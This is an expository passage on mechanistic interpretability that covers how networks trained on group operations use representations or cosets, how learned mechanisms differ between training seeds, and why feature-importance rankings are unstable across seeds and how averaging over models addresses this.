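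A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the operations. It is *irreducible* if it cannot be split into smaller representations. In addition modulo p, each frequency f gives an irreducible representation that assigns the number a a rotation by 2πfa/p. In S₅, the *sign* representation assigns 1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. The *standard* representation uses 4 × 4 matrices that permute five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions.

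Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve group tasks by multiplying these matrices. A network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each answer c the logit

tr ρ(abc⁻¹),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and c⁻¹ undoes c. This is highest when c = ab. For modular addition it reduces to the cosine formula, multiplied by two.

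Chughtai and colleagues examined one S₅ network in detail. Its logits were largely a mixture of the formulas for the sign and standard representations, which explained 84.8% of the variance. Keeping only these two components lowered the test loss by 70%. Networks trained from different random seeds differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. The researchers concluded that the general algorithm was universal but its implementation was not.

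The choice among representations of S₅ differs from the choice among frequencies modulo a prime, because renaming the five objects cannot turn the one-dimensional sign representation into the four-dimensional standard one. Two networks with different representations therefore have different divisions, not just different role assignments.

Some choices are also more likely than others. In networks trained on S₄, the group of rearrangements of four objects, He et al. found that neurons settled more often on higher-dimensional representations. A representation of dimension d has d² components in a neuron's random starting weights, so higher-dimensional representations start with an advantage. The quantity that training increases can reach higher values with low-dimensional representations, but the initial advantage outweighed this.

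### Cosets and an arbitrary order of scores

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the same architecture in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but explained the result differently. A *subgroup* is a set of operations in which combining any two members, or undoing one, gives a member of the set. For example, the 24 rearrangements in S₅ that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed operation, always on the same side, gives a *coset*. The 24 rearrangements that move object 5 to place 1 are one coset of this subgroup.

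A pair of neurons can detect whether the combined rearrangement belongs to this coset. The five places are given the scores 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The first rearrangement moves object 5 to some place j, and the second moves whatever is in some place i to place 1. One neuron computes the score of i minus the score of j, which is zero exactly when i = j, meaning that object 5 ends up in place 1. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so the second neuron computes the same difference with the opposite sign. If both neurons output zero, the combined rearrangement is in the coset.

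There are 25 combinations of an object and a final place, and together they identify every rearrangement. A full set of such detectors covers all five objects, but the order of the five scores is still arbitrary, because any of the 5! = 120 orders would work equally well.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the rearrangements of six objects. For each neuron, they searched all the subgroups for the one whose cosets best explained its values. In over 99.2% of neurons, the values varied less within cosets than overall, and in most of these neurons they were almost constant within each coset. Removing the remaining neurons did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, and the other two reached 98% and 99%.

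They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets a single neuron detect both positive and negative differences. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, as the coset account predicts. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except with the one-dimensional sign representation.

The two accounts also classify networks differently. Neurons that respond to the cosets of one ten-member subgroup used different representations in different runs, so these networks did the same thing only in terms of cosets.

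### An attempt to combine the two accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that accounts for both observations. A representation can permute a finite set of vectors, such as the five points of the standard representation. Let b and b′ be vectors from this set, and let a now stand for a fixed vector that all the neurons in a circuit share. For inputs x and y and a possible answer z, the neuron's weights are, up to scaling,

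bᵀρ(x)a for x, −aᵀρ(y)b′ for y, and −bᵀρ(z)b′ for z.

The circuit has neurons for every pair (b, b′). For each of the 120 rearrangements x, ρ(x) only permutes the five vectors, so bᵀρ(x)a takes at most five values. These are the scores that Stander and colleagues saw on the five cosets. The direction of a determines which score goes with which vector, so the arbitrary order of the scores comes from a.

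Wu and colleagues tested the explanation by turning it into a computer-checked lower bound on accuracy. For 45% of their S₅ networks, the bound was at least 95%, and computing it was three times faster than trying every input. Explanations from the earlier papers alone gave no useful bound. The remaining networks might work differently, or the bound might be too loose for them.

A theorem by He and colleagues supports part of this picture. They prove that, for every finite group, training on the full table almost always leads each neuron to a single irreducible representation, together with its mirror image if it has one. The proof uses squared activations and an approximation of the loss that holds early in training. The resulting weights have the form that Wu and colleagues describe, including the shared vector a. But the theorem does not require b and b′ to come from a finite set, so it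 does not by itself predict cosets.

### Is there one algorithm behind every run?

McCracken and colleagues make the strongest claim of unity, that all the networks they trained on modular addition follow one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 modulo 7 and 10 modulo 13 is 10. Each remainder defines a coset, and the answer is the number that the cosets share.

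A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that are close together on the circle of a given frequency. For p = 7, the neighbours of 0 are 6 and 1 at frequency 1, and 3 and 4 at frequency 2. If one group of neurons narrows the answer to {6, 0, 1} and another to {3, 0, 4}, the answer must be 0. On this view, Clock and Pizza are two ways of computing which approximate coset contains the answer.

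Sine waves described the first-layer neurons well across networks with one to four layers, prime and composite moduli, and many training settings. In multilayer perceptrons, McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons in every layer with fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy. Deeper layers of transformers needed additional waves that depend directly on a + b. Networks differed in which frequencies they used, how many they used, and how they combined the two inputs.

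Part of this unity follows from the task. To compare neurons, McCracken and colleagues multiply the numbers by a constant so that each neuron has frequency 1. For a prime modulus, this relabelling makes frequencies interchangeable, so neurons that differ only in frequency must look alike afterwards.

The definition of approximate cosets is also very broad. Any sine wave is positive on an arc of its circle, so every ReLU neuron with a sinusoidal input fires on an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem holds for all sinusoidal neurons. The substantial findings are that trained neurons are consistently sinusoidal and that a few frequencies suffice.

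The networks without clean circles are a harder test of this account. Some of their curves may be mixtures of several sine waves, in which case individual neurons could still fit it. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will explain networks trained on any group. They base this on their own results for modular addition and those of Stander and colleagues for permutations, but they did not test the groups in between.

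## How far mechanisms differ between training runs

Two training runs of the same network with different seeds can differ by as little as a relabeling of internal parts or as much as the algorithm learned. We need to specify which kind of difference we mean before counting how often seeds disagree.

### Role assignments, divisions and algorithms

A copy of the counting network trained from a new seed could assign the roles differently, with g in b's place, or use a different division, such as groups of two, two, three and three. It could also use a different algorithm, such as the symmetric design, which marks first occurrences and counts them.

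These cases differ in what it takes to make the hidden values of the two networks agree:

| What differs | What makes the hidden values agree |
|---|---|
| Order or coordinates of the parts | Matching the parts |
| Role assignment | Matching the parts and renaming the letters in one network's input |
| Division | Nothing, though both networks contain similar kinds of component |
| Algorithm | Nothing, and the same intervention can have different effects |

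If b and g have swapped roles between the two networks, for example, the first should treat "bead" as the second treats "gead". There are 3,628,800 possible renamings, but ablation narrows the search to the 2,304 that map single letters to single letters and groups of four to groups of four.

Ablation can also show that two networks use different algorithms. In Enouen's network, ablating a layer 1 head ruins performance only on strings with that head's letters. In the symmetric design, ablating the counting head would ruin performance on most strings, whichever letters they contain. Group sizes alone can't show whether two networks use the same algorithm, because both could have groups of four but count the letters in them differently. To tell two algorithms apart, researchers need an intervention that would affect their results differently.

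### Why comparisons before matching exaggerate the difference

Weights can change a great deal without any effect on the output. One such change is to rotate a head's queries and keys together, or its values and outputs together. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) counts 580,608 independent directions for these rotations in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters.

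The counting network has even more freedom relative to its size. Each of its eight heads allows any invertible 8 × 8 matrix between queries and keys and another between values and outputs, which gives 8 × 2 × 64 = 1,024 directions. The residual stream has no normalization, so any invertible 32 × 32 change of its coordinates adds another 1,024. The weights can therefore move in 2,048 of 9,600 directions without changing any logit. A comparison of raw weights would count movement in these directions as a difference between networks.

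Comparing head 0 in one run with head 0 in another is also misleading. If the order of four heads is random, a given head has only a one in four chance of having the same number in both runs.

Matching two networks can also hide a difference between them. A rotation can map any ten perpendicular vectors of equal length onto any other ten of that length. If the letter embeddings had this form, they would match perfectly between any two networks, even if the letters had different roles in later layers. A useful comparison therefore has to include the layers where the roles appear.

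### A seed test for the counting network

The counting network is so small that testing how its roles vary between seeds would take little compute. One could train 200 copies, keep those that make no mistakes, and measure how much each layer 1 head contributes to the count of each letter.

One can measure how much a layer 1 head contributes to counting the c in "abac" by running the network on "abac" but giving that head the output it had on "abaa", where a letter already in the string replaces the c. The fall in the predicted count is that head's contribution. Averaging over many strings gives a table of ten letters by four heads. In Enouen's account, each letter would have one entry near 1 and three near 0. If two heads share a letter in another network, the record should show each head's share instead of forcing the letter into one group.

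If the letters are interchangeable, every pair is equally likely to share a group. Groups of one, one, four and four contain 0 + 0 + 6 + 6 = 12 of the 45 possible pairs, so two given letters share a group with probability 12/45, or about 27%. Other divisions give other values:

| Group sizes | Chance that two given letters share a group |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 4, 4 | 12/45 = 27% |
| 2, 2, 3, 3 | 8/45 = 18% |
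| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10/45 = 22% |
| 1, 1, 1, 7 | 21/45 = 47% |

If the division varies between seeds, the expected share is the average over the networks.

With 200 networks of the first kind, a given pair should share a group in about 53, with a standard deviation of 6. Some of the 45 pairs will differ from 53 by more than that by chance, so to keep the risk of any false alarm near 5%, a pair should count as unusual only if it shares a group in fewer than 33 or more than 73 networks (roughly 16% and 37%). With 1,000 networks, the limits narrow to about 22% and 31%.

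The pairs are not independent, because every network of this kind contributes exactly 12. A stricter test would be to rename each network's letters at random thousands of times and check how often the pair counts are as uneven as the real ones. Another useful check is to count how often each letter is alone. Each letter should be alone in 20% of the networks.

A clear departure from the symmetric pattern would reveal a hidden asymmetry in the data or the code. For instance, a data generator that built strings with n distinct letters from the first n letters of the alphabet would use the letter "a" far more often than "j". To find the source, the experimenter can randomly assign letters to rows of the embedding table before each run, then record every role by both letter and row number. A bias that follows the letter comes from the data, while one that follows the row number comes from the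 code or the starting weights.

The relabelling argument predicts equal frequencies, so this part of the test mainly checks that the argument's conditions hold. The distribution of divisions is less certain. Nearly every seed may produce groups of one, one, four and four, or Enouen's network may be rare.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that studying a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treats seed-specific details as noise to average over. Here the average would be misleading because it would give every letter its own detector one fifth of the time, which describes none of the networks. Researchers have to identify the division in each network before averaging.

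### Two algorithms for sorting

Starting weights alone can determine which algorithm a network learns. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer and no positional encodings, to sort lists of numbers. In most experiments, each list had 16 different numbers. Every run used the same data in the same order.

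All the trained networks sorted random lists perfectly. When Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of all the others fell to about zero. This measurement doesn't require matching parts between networks, because it removes a whole layer whose place in the network is fixed.

In the networks that do not need the second attention layer, the first one spreads its attention over an average of about 3.6 candidates for the next number. Gatmiry and colleagues suspect that the later feed-forward layers choose among them. In the other networks, each attention layer focuses on about 1.5 numbers. The first layer appears to supply an upper limit for the next number, which narrows the second layer's search. When the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number, the second layer usually attended most to a number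 between the current one and the chosen one.

The two algorithms also perform differently on unusual inputs, which a relabelling could not cause. Networks that rely on one attention layer fail on lists of consecutive integers, which are very rare among random lists of 16. They also fail on longer lists because the gaps between values are smaller, while the two-layer solutions sort these lists almost perfectly.

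When the task was to find the smallest number, the networks that needed only one attention layer did better on long lists than those that used both. In a third task, making up a sum from coins, the seeds were spread more evenly between the two extremes.

Networks that use the same sorting algorithm can still differ in whether the first layer handles small gaps between numbers alone. Without their second attention layer, most of the two-layer sorting networks could still find the next number when it was only 1 larger than the current one, but a minority could not.

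### Two algorithms for tracking permutations

Language models can also learn different algorithms in different training runs. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to track three or five objects through 100 rearrangements and output the arrangement after each one. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a model pretrained on ordinary text.

The *associative* algorithm combines neighbouring rearrangements, then combines the results, doubling the number of rearrangements each result covers at every layer. Seven doublings are enough for 100 rearrangements. The *parity-associative* algorithm first computes whether the total number of swaps is even or odd. With three objects, this cuts the six possible arrangements to three. Later layers find the right one by the same doubling process.

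Li and colleagues told the algorithms apart with linear probes, simple classifiers used to predict a quantity from the hidden vectors. Probes could predict the parity several layers before the full answer in parity-associative models, but only at the last layer or not at all in associative models.

A second test used pairs of sequences that differed only in their first rearrangement. The researchers copied the hidden vectors of the early positions from one run into the other and measured how much the answer changed. In parity-associative models, copying at the middle layers restored part of the information about the final arrangement but not its parity. Both tests always indicated the same algorithm for a given model. Attention patterns were consistent with these results. In a parity-associative model for three objects, the most parity-sensitive head favoured odd rearrangements at 90% of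 the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% in an associative model.

GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm after pretraining and the parity-associative one when trained from scratch. Some runs that differed only in the order of their training data ended with different algorithms. The algorithm affects performance, since associative models generally handled longer sequences better. In parity-associative models, the parity stayed correct at lengths where the full answer had become unreliable.

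The parity-associative models for three objects are also a rare example of language models whose role assignments vary. Their hidden vectors for the six arrangements form a triangular prism, with the three even arrangements on one triangular face and the three odd ones on the other. Each edge between the faces pairs an even arrangement with an odd one. Li and colleagues found the prism in every such model they examined, but the pairs differed from model to model.

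Three even arrangements can be paired with three odd ones in six ways. Three of these pairings swap the digits in two fixed places. For instance, swapping the first two digits pairs 123 with 213, 312 with 132, and 231 with 321. The other three swap two fixed digits wherever they appear. Swapping 1 and 2, for instance, pairs 123 with 213, 312 with 321, and 231 with 132. Renaming the objects permutes the places and the digits together, so it can turn one swap of places into another but never into a swap of digits. Two models that use the same kind of swap can therefore have the same division but different role assignments, while a model that swaps places and one that swaps digits have different divisions.

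Some pairings may be more likely than others, because runs that start from the same pretrained weights share any differences between the tokens that those weights contain.

### Attention heads across seeds of a language model

For models trained on ordinary text, it is harder to say when two components are the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which they can correspond:

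- functional: they do the same job
- developmental: they form at a similar point in training
- positional: they occupy the same layer or a similar relative depth
- relational: they interact with other components in the same way
- configurational: they occupy a similar region of weight or activation space

In a symmetric task, whether two networks match functionally can depend on how specifically a component's job is described. Two counting networks may have no corresponding detector if the job is "detect b", but they may correspond perfectly if it is "detect some single letter".

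Trott studied heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one. The study covered nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. Using sentences from ten English stories, Trott measured the average share of each head's attention that went to the previous token.

These heads formed at nearly the same time in every seed, after about 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens). The curves of the strongest head's attention had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their strongest heads attended more strongly to the previous token. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, so the shared timing of the rise is better evidence of similarity than the correlations are.

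The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, but layers are not interchangeable, so the difference in layer is a real one. Trott measured only where the heads attend, and did not test what they contribute to the models' predictions.

Other studies have found similar results. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looked for attention heads that help resolve ambiguous words. Biderman and colleagues note that the layer containing these heads varied between seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared small language models trained from four seeds and found that they shared much of their large-scale structure.

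The number of heads that carry an answer can also vary. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a model on one prompt but replaced the outputs of selected heads with those from a second prompt that had a different correct answer. If the model then ranked the second answer above the first, the selected heads carried the relevant information. The researchers looked for the smallest set of heads that caused this change more than 90% of the time.

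In ten runs of Pythia-160m, that set contained one, two, three or five heads, although all ten models were 91–99% accurate on the task. The model with one head in the set was 99% accurate, and the one with five was 97% accurate. The researchers also found that the number of hidden units needed for a simpler task varied among 30 recurrent networks, all of which performed it perfectly.

Part of the variation may come from the 90% threshold. A set of three heads passes the test if it succeeds 90.1% of the time but fails at 89.9%. In one recurrent network, the smallest set shrank from four units to three between two training checkpoints as the best set of three crossed the threshold. But the threshold could hardly explain the whole range from one head to five.

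### Sparse autoencoders on another seed

Some large differences between language models disappear after matching. The evidence comes from *sparse autoencoders*, small extra networks that researchers train to break hidden vectors into features. The encoder turns a hidden vector into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. The decoder has one direction per feature, together called the dictionary, and rebuilds the vector by adding up these directions, each scaled by its feature's strength. *Explained variance* measures how closely the rebuilt vectors match the originals. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse.

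*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) took an autoencoder trained on the hidden vectors of one network and applied it to networks trained from other seeds. The experiments used small transformers with 104,448 parameters that check sequences of brackets, and nine seeds of Pythia-70m. In the bracket networks, explained variance was negative at every internal point tested. McCann then used one batch of data to find the single rotation that best aligned the other network's hidden vectors with those of the original network. With this rotation, explained variance in the bracket networks rose to within 0.025 of the autoencoder's score on the original network, and in Pythia-70m it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

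The rotations were about as large as random ones. A random rotation matrix in 512 dimensions is typically at a distance of about √(2 × 512) = 32.00 from the identity, and the average distance in Pythia-70m was 31.99. Without matching, the same direction in two networks would probably not represent the same thing.

Most of the explained variance could come from aligning the overall shape of the data, so a high value does not establish that the networks share features. McCann also gave the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as a bracket network's hidden vectors, and explained variance was still 0.94 to 0.98.

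A stricter test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both networks. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between a feature's strengths in two seeds was at most 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Even in the best layer, only about half of the features had a correlation above 0.5. McCann also aligned the weights of the bracket networks and found that the effects of ablating their components had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.69. Rotation accounts for much but not all of the apparent difference between networks.

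When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia seed, the dictionaries resembled each other without any rotation, which is hard to reconcile with random rotations. In the intermediate layers, the average cosine similarity between best-matching directions was 0.91 to 0.93. If the directions were unrelated, the best match among 4,096 features in 512 dimensions would typically be about 0.16. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many directions moved little during training.

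### Variation in the analysis of one network

Analyses of the same network can also differ. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) retrained sparse autoencoders with different seeds and counted how many features in one dictionary had a match in the other. The share of features with a match was 91.8% for dictionaries of 512 features, 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768. If we train separate large autoencoders on two networks, nearly half of their features may fail to match even if the networks are identical. McCann's transfer test avoids this problem by using one autoencoder for both networks.

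*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses reruns with different seeds to check a method for splitting a network into parts. Similar results across reruns suggest that the method has found the right parts, but don't prove it, since a method with a consistent bias would also produce similar results.

*Circuit discovery* looks for a small set of components that is enough to produce a particular behaviour on a set of examples, and the result also depends on which examples are used. According to *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that one common method finds markedly different circuits for the same behaviour in the same network when the prompts are paraphrased.

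Anani and colleagues reduce this instability by repeating the search on random subsets of the examples. In their image experiments, they deleted each example with probability 0.6, ran the search, and repeated this 1,000 times. They kept a component only if they had high confidence that more than 95% of such searches would include it. With these settings, the resulting circuit provably stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces any one example. Larger sets of examples allow guarantees for up to 59 such changes.

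The stable circuits were also smaller. In an image classifier, the best ordinary circuits used 70% of the components and reached 83% accuracy, while the stable ones used 34% and reached 95%. In a GPT-2 task that required identifying the right person in a sentence, both kinds reached 100% accuracy, but the ordinary circuits used 30% of the connections and the stable ones used 13%. The guarantee covers changes to the examples but not to the network, so a network trained from another seed may still have a different stable circuit.

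Small samples also cause errors. When He and colleagues estimated success rates from only 100 prompts, they accepted false claims about circuits close to the threshold 38% of the time. To separate this noise from differences between networks, researchers can repeat the analysis several times on each network, with new examples and new analysis seeds. Two networks differ only to the extent that their results disagree more than repeated analyses of the same network do. In the counting network this noise should be small, because ablation had all-or-nothing effects.

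### What interchangeable inputs can explain

The relabelling argument does not apply to ordinary language, because words are not interchangeable. Swapping "the" and "violin" throughout a training text would change which sentences are common and which words follow each of the two. Even where the argument does apply, relabelling cannot move a head to another layer, change the number of heads that carry an answer, or replace one algorithm with another. The differences that Trott and He and colleagues found must therefore have other causes. For example, several solutions may have similar losses, and the starting weights or the order of the data may determine which one a network learns.

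Interchangeable parts explain more of the apparent variation in language models than interchangeable inputs do, including the arbitrary numbering of heads and the rotations inside each head. No study has estimated how much of the remaining variation comes from interchangeable inputs. The pairings in the permutation models are a clear candidate for such variation, but researchers trained those models on a symmetric task.

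Some of the difference that remained between McCann's bracket networks after matching might have the same origin. The networks' task uses three kinds of bracket that follow the same rules, and a rotation fitted to identical inputs cannot undo a relabelling of the kinds. Repeating the comparison after renaming the brackets in one network's input would test this.

First names are nearly interchangeable in ordinary text, so different heads could handle different names, as the heads in the counting network handle different letters. He et al. tested GPT-2 models on prompts containing names, but they measured success across all the prompts together, which would not reveal such a split.

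## What an explanation of one network says about another

In Enouen's account of the counting network, layer 1 head 0 detects b. This will probably be false of a copy trained from a new seed. If the copy again divides its letters into groups of one, one, four and four, and its heads come in a random order, head 0 has a 1 in 2 chance of handling a single letter, and that letter has a 1 in 10 chance of being b. The probability that head 0 detects b is therefore 5%. But most of Enouen's analysis would still apply once someone worked out which letters had changed places.

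### Three levels of explanation

"Head 0 detects b" can be a claim about one network, about a pattern that also fits another network after relabelling, or about what training tends to produce.

| Level | Claim | Prediction for a new seed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network claim | In this network, layer 1 head 0 detects b. | None | Strings with a b still get the right count after ablation of head 0. |
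| Pattern claim | One head detects a single letter, and the other letters fill the other roles that Enouen found. | Some relabelling of the letters and reordering of the heads makes Enouen's account fit. | No relabelling and reordering makes it fit. |
| Training claim | With these settings, a given share of networks have this division, and each letter is equally likely to fill each role. | A probability for each division and each role assignment | Frequencies over many seeds that differ from these probabilities by more than chance allows |

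Whether a network claim is true depends only on the weights of one network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A mathematical philosophy of explanations in mechanistic interpretability* that the question of how well an explanation fits a given model is well defined. Enouen's ablations are one way to answer it.

An auditor of a deployed network needs a network claim. If the auditor wants to know which strings the network will miscount when head 0 fails, it doesn't matter that another seed might have put g there. But the answer holds only for the weights the auditor examined, so the auditor has to start again if the developer retrains the network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation covers just one arbitrary member of the *Rashomon set*, the set of models that perform almost equally well.

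A pattern claim reduces the work of analysing a second network. The researcher can ablate the layer 1 heads to find out which relabellings to try, and then only has to check whether the rest of Enouen's account fits that network.

Some roles carry over from one network to another, but others do not. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) compared two transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Both had a similar number of heads that attended to neighbouring words. Only the first had a head that focused on locations, which the researchers had judged important for summarizing.

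Within a single training run, a description of the general pattern can also stay true for longer than a claim about specific components. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. The attention heads that performed a given function sometimes changed, while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

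A training claim is useful for choosing an architecture or predicting what the next hundred networks will look like. A single network can refute it only if the claim rules something out entirely. Two summarization models are too few to establish how often a location head forms, which takes many seeds, as in the test with 200 copies of the counting network.

These levels are independent of Trott's axes, which describe how two components can correspond. A network, pattern or training claim can be about a head's function, its position or when it forms.

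### Why no ranking fits every network

Many explanations rank a network's inputs by importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that such a ranking cannot be a network claim for every seed at once. Let φⱼ(f) be the importance of input j in network f, by whatever measure the researcher prefers. They define three properties of a ranking:

- It is *faithful* to f if it places j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
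- It is *stable* if it is the same for every network that training can produce.
- It is *complete* if, for any two inputs, it places one above the other.

The theorem states that no ranking has all three properties if training can produce two networks that order some pair of inputs in opposite ways.

Two letters are enough to prove that a ranking of letters by importance cannot always be both faithful and stable. Let the importance of a letter be the length of its embedding, and suppose that a network has lengths of 3 for b and 2 for g. Swapping the rows for b and g in the token embedding gives a second network that counts equally well, with lengths of 2 for b and 3 for g. A faithful ranking places b above g for the first network and g above b for the second. A stable ranking must be the same for both networks, so it cannot be faithful to both.

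This proof does not use completeness, because under the definition above even a tie between b and g is unfaithful to both networks. Completeness matters only under a weaker definition, in which a ranking is faithful if it does not contradict the network. A ranking that leaves b and g tied can then be both faithful and stable. Caraker and colleagues use this weaker definition to evaluate their own remedy.

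As Caraker and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix, a fixed ranking trivially cannot agree with networks that disagree with each other. Showing when networks disagree is harder. Their argument resembles the relabelling argument for role assignments. If the data and the training procedure treat two inputs alike, each order is equally likely, so any fixed order contradicts half of the networks.

The argument also requires the two inputs to have unequal importance in at least some networks. If every seed led to a fully symmetric mechanism, the importances would always be equal, and no ranking could contradict them. Caraker and colleagues give what they describe as an informal argument that exact equality almost never occurs. Enouen's analysis shows that the counting network meets the requirement, because b and g clearly have different roles in it.

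Most of their evidence comes from tables of data with correlated columns, which are only approximately interchangeable. They trained 50 models on measurements of breast tumours using gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. They measured importance with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs. Two measurements of cell size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", had a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped at a rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

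The order of two correlated inputs is unstable only if they are similarly useful. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" had a correlation of 0.82, but one was clearly more important than the other, and their order flipped at a rate of only 2%.

Neural networks were less consistent than the tree models. Across 20 small networks trained on the same data, 87% of pairs of inputs had a flip rate above 10%. Estimating the importances involves some random sampling, but when Caraker and colleagues repeated the estimate 20 times on a single network, only 11% of pairs had a flip rate above 10%. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between networks.

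### Averaging over networks

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose, called DASH, is to train M networks from different seeds and average the importances:

φ̄ⱼ = (φⱼ(f₁) + … + φⱼ(f_M)) / M.

In the two-letter example, b and g both have an average of 2.5, so they are tied. A random set of networks rarely gives an exact tie, so Caraker and colleagues compare the average difference with its uncertainty:

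Z = |φ̄ⱼ − φ̄ₖ| / (s/√M),

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two importances across networks. If Z is below 1.96, they treat the order as unreliable and report a tie.

On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9 between inputs, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), reports that averaging raised a measure of the rankings' stability from 0.339 to 0.925 on the breast cancer data. On a housing dataset where the rankings were already stable, the measure rose only from 0.97 to 0.98.

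Averaging takes many models to reliably rank two inputs that are almost equally important. The order of worst perimeter and worst area still flipped 29.8% of the time when averaged over 25 models. It stopped flipping with 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so every set of that size may have been the same set. Getting the flip rate below 5% would take about 120 models, according to the paper's formula.

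A tie among ten letters also discards log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits, the information needed to pick one of their 10! possible orders. If the letters are interchangeable, a new seed would produce a new random order, so Caraker and colleagues regard the lost bits as unreliable. They are right about a training claim, but the bits are reliable for a network claim because they describe the network's actual weights.

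A pattern claim does not name the inputs, so it produces neither an unstable ranking nor a tie. For example, "One letter has an embedding of length 3 and the other of length 2" is true of both networks in the proof. This claim keeps the inequality that is lost in the average, and omits only which letter has the longer embedding.

### A test on ten transformers

In the repository for *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker reports a similar test on the internal components of ten transformers trained independently on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. Caraker ranked each network's components by activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different input and measures the effect. The rankings of different networks had a correlation of only 0.54, and each of the four attention heads in layer 0 ranked first in at least one network.

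Random numbering of the heads would explain the second finding. If each head is equally likely to rank first, there is a 78% chance that all four do so at least once in ten networks. Four heads have 24 possible orders, and ten networks can show at most ten of them, so Caraker overstates the result by describing it as the full symmetry of the four heads.

The test concerns interchangeable parts, not interchangeable inputs, so the low correlation is not evidence that a network assigns arbitrary roles to interchangeable inputs, as the counting network does to letters.

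Caraker's remedy is to average the importance of all the heads in a layer, separately for each network, which raised the correlation between networks to 0.98. But averaging gives every head in a layer the same score, so the correlation no longer depends on how heads within a layer differ. If the networks had two layers of heads and no other components, the correlation would be perfect whenever the same layer had the higher average in both.

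Sorting each layer's heads by importance before comparing networks would also remove the arbitrary numbering. It would preserve how importance is distributed among the heads, such as one head accounting for most of it and three for little.

Caraker also tested fine-tuned GPT-2 networks and found a correlation of 0.993. These networks presumably inherited their heads' roles from the same pretrained weights. A claim about one network can therefore carry over to another if both started from the same weights.

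### When the average describes no network

An explanation averaged over several networks may be true of none of them. In the two-letter example, the embeddings of b and g have an average length of 2.5, but neither network has an embedding of that length. Someone who relied on the average to edit b's embedding in either network would misjudge the effect.

This matters when one particular model makes the decision. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications and trained 25 models to decide on them. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for the rejection depended on the model. The most common disagreement was between salary and bonus. Averaging across the models made the main reason completely stable. But if the lender's model rejected someone because of salary and the main reason in the average is the bonus, the lender gives that applicant an incorrect reason.

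Caraker and colleagues partly accept this objection. They intend the average to explain what a class of models learns, rather than to explain one model. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting its own scores alongside the average, with a warning about instability. They also note that a deployed model with a fixed seed has a perfectly reproducible ranking. The instability appears only when someone retrains the model or compares it with others.

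Even as a claim about training, the average is incomplete. If b and g have the same average, every network may treat them alike, or each may strongly favour one of them at random. The spread across networks distinguishes these cases. In the two-letter example, b's length varies between 2 and 3, but it would not vary in a set of identical symmetric networks.

### A method that carries over

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, requires that a method for explaining one network also work on networks trained from other seeds, but allows the explanation itself to differ. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of small networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters each, for testing such methods.

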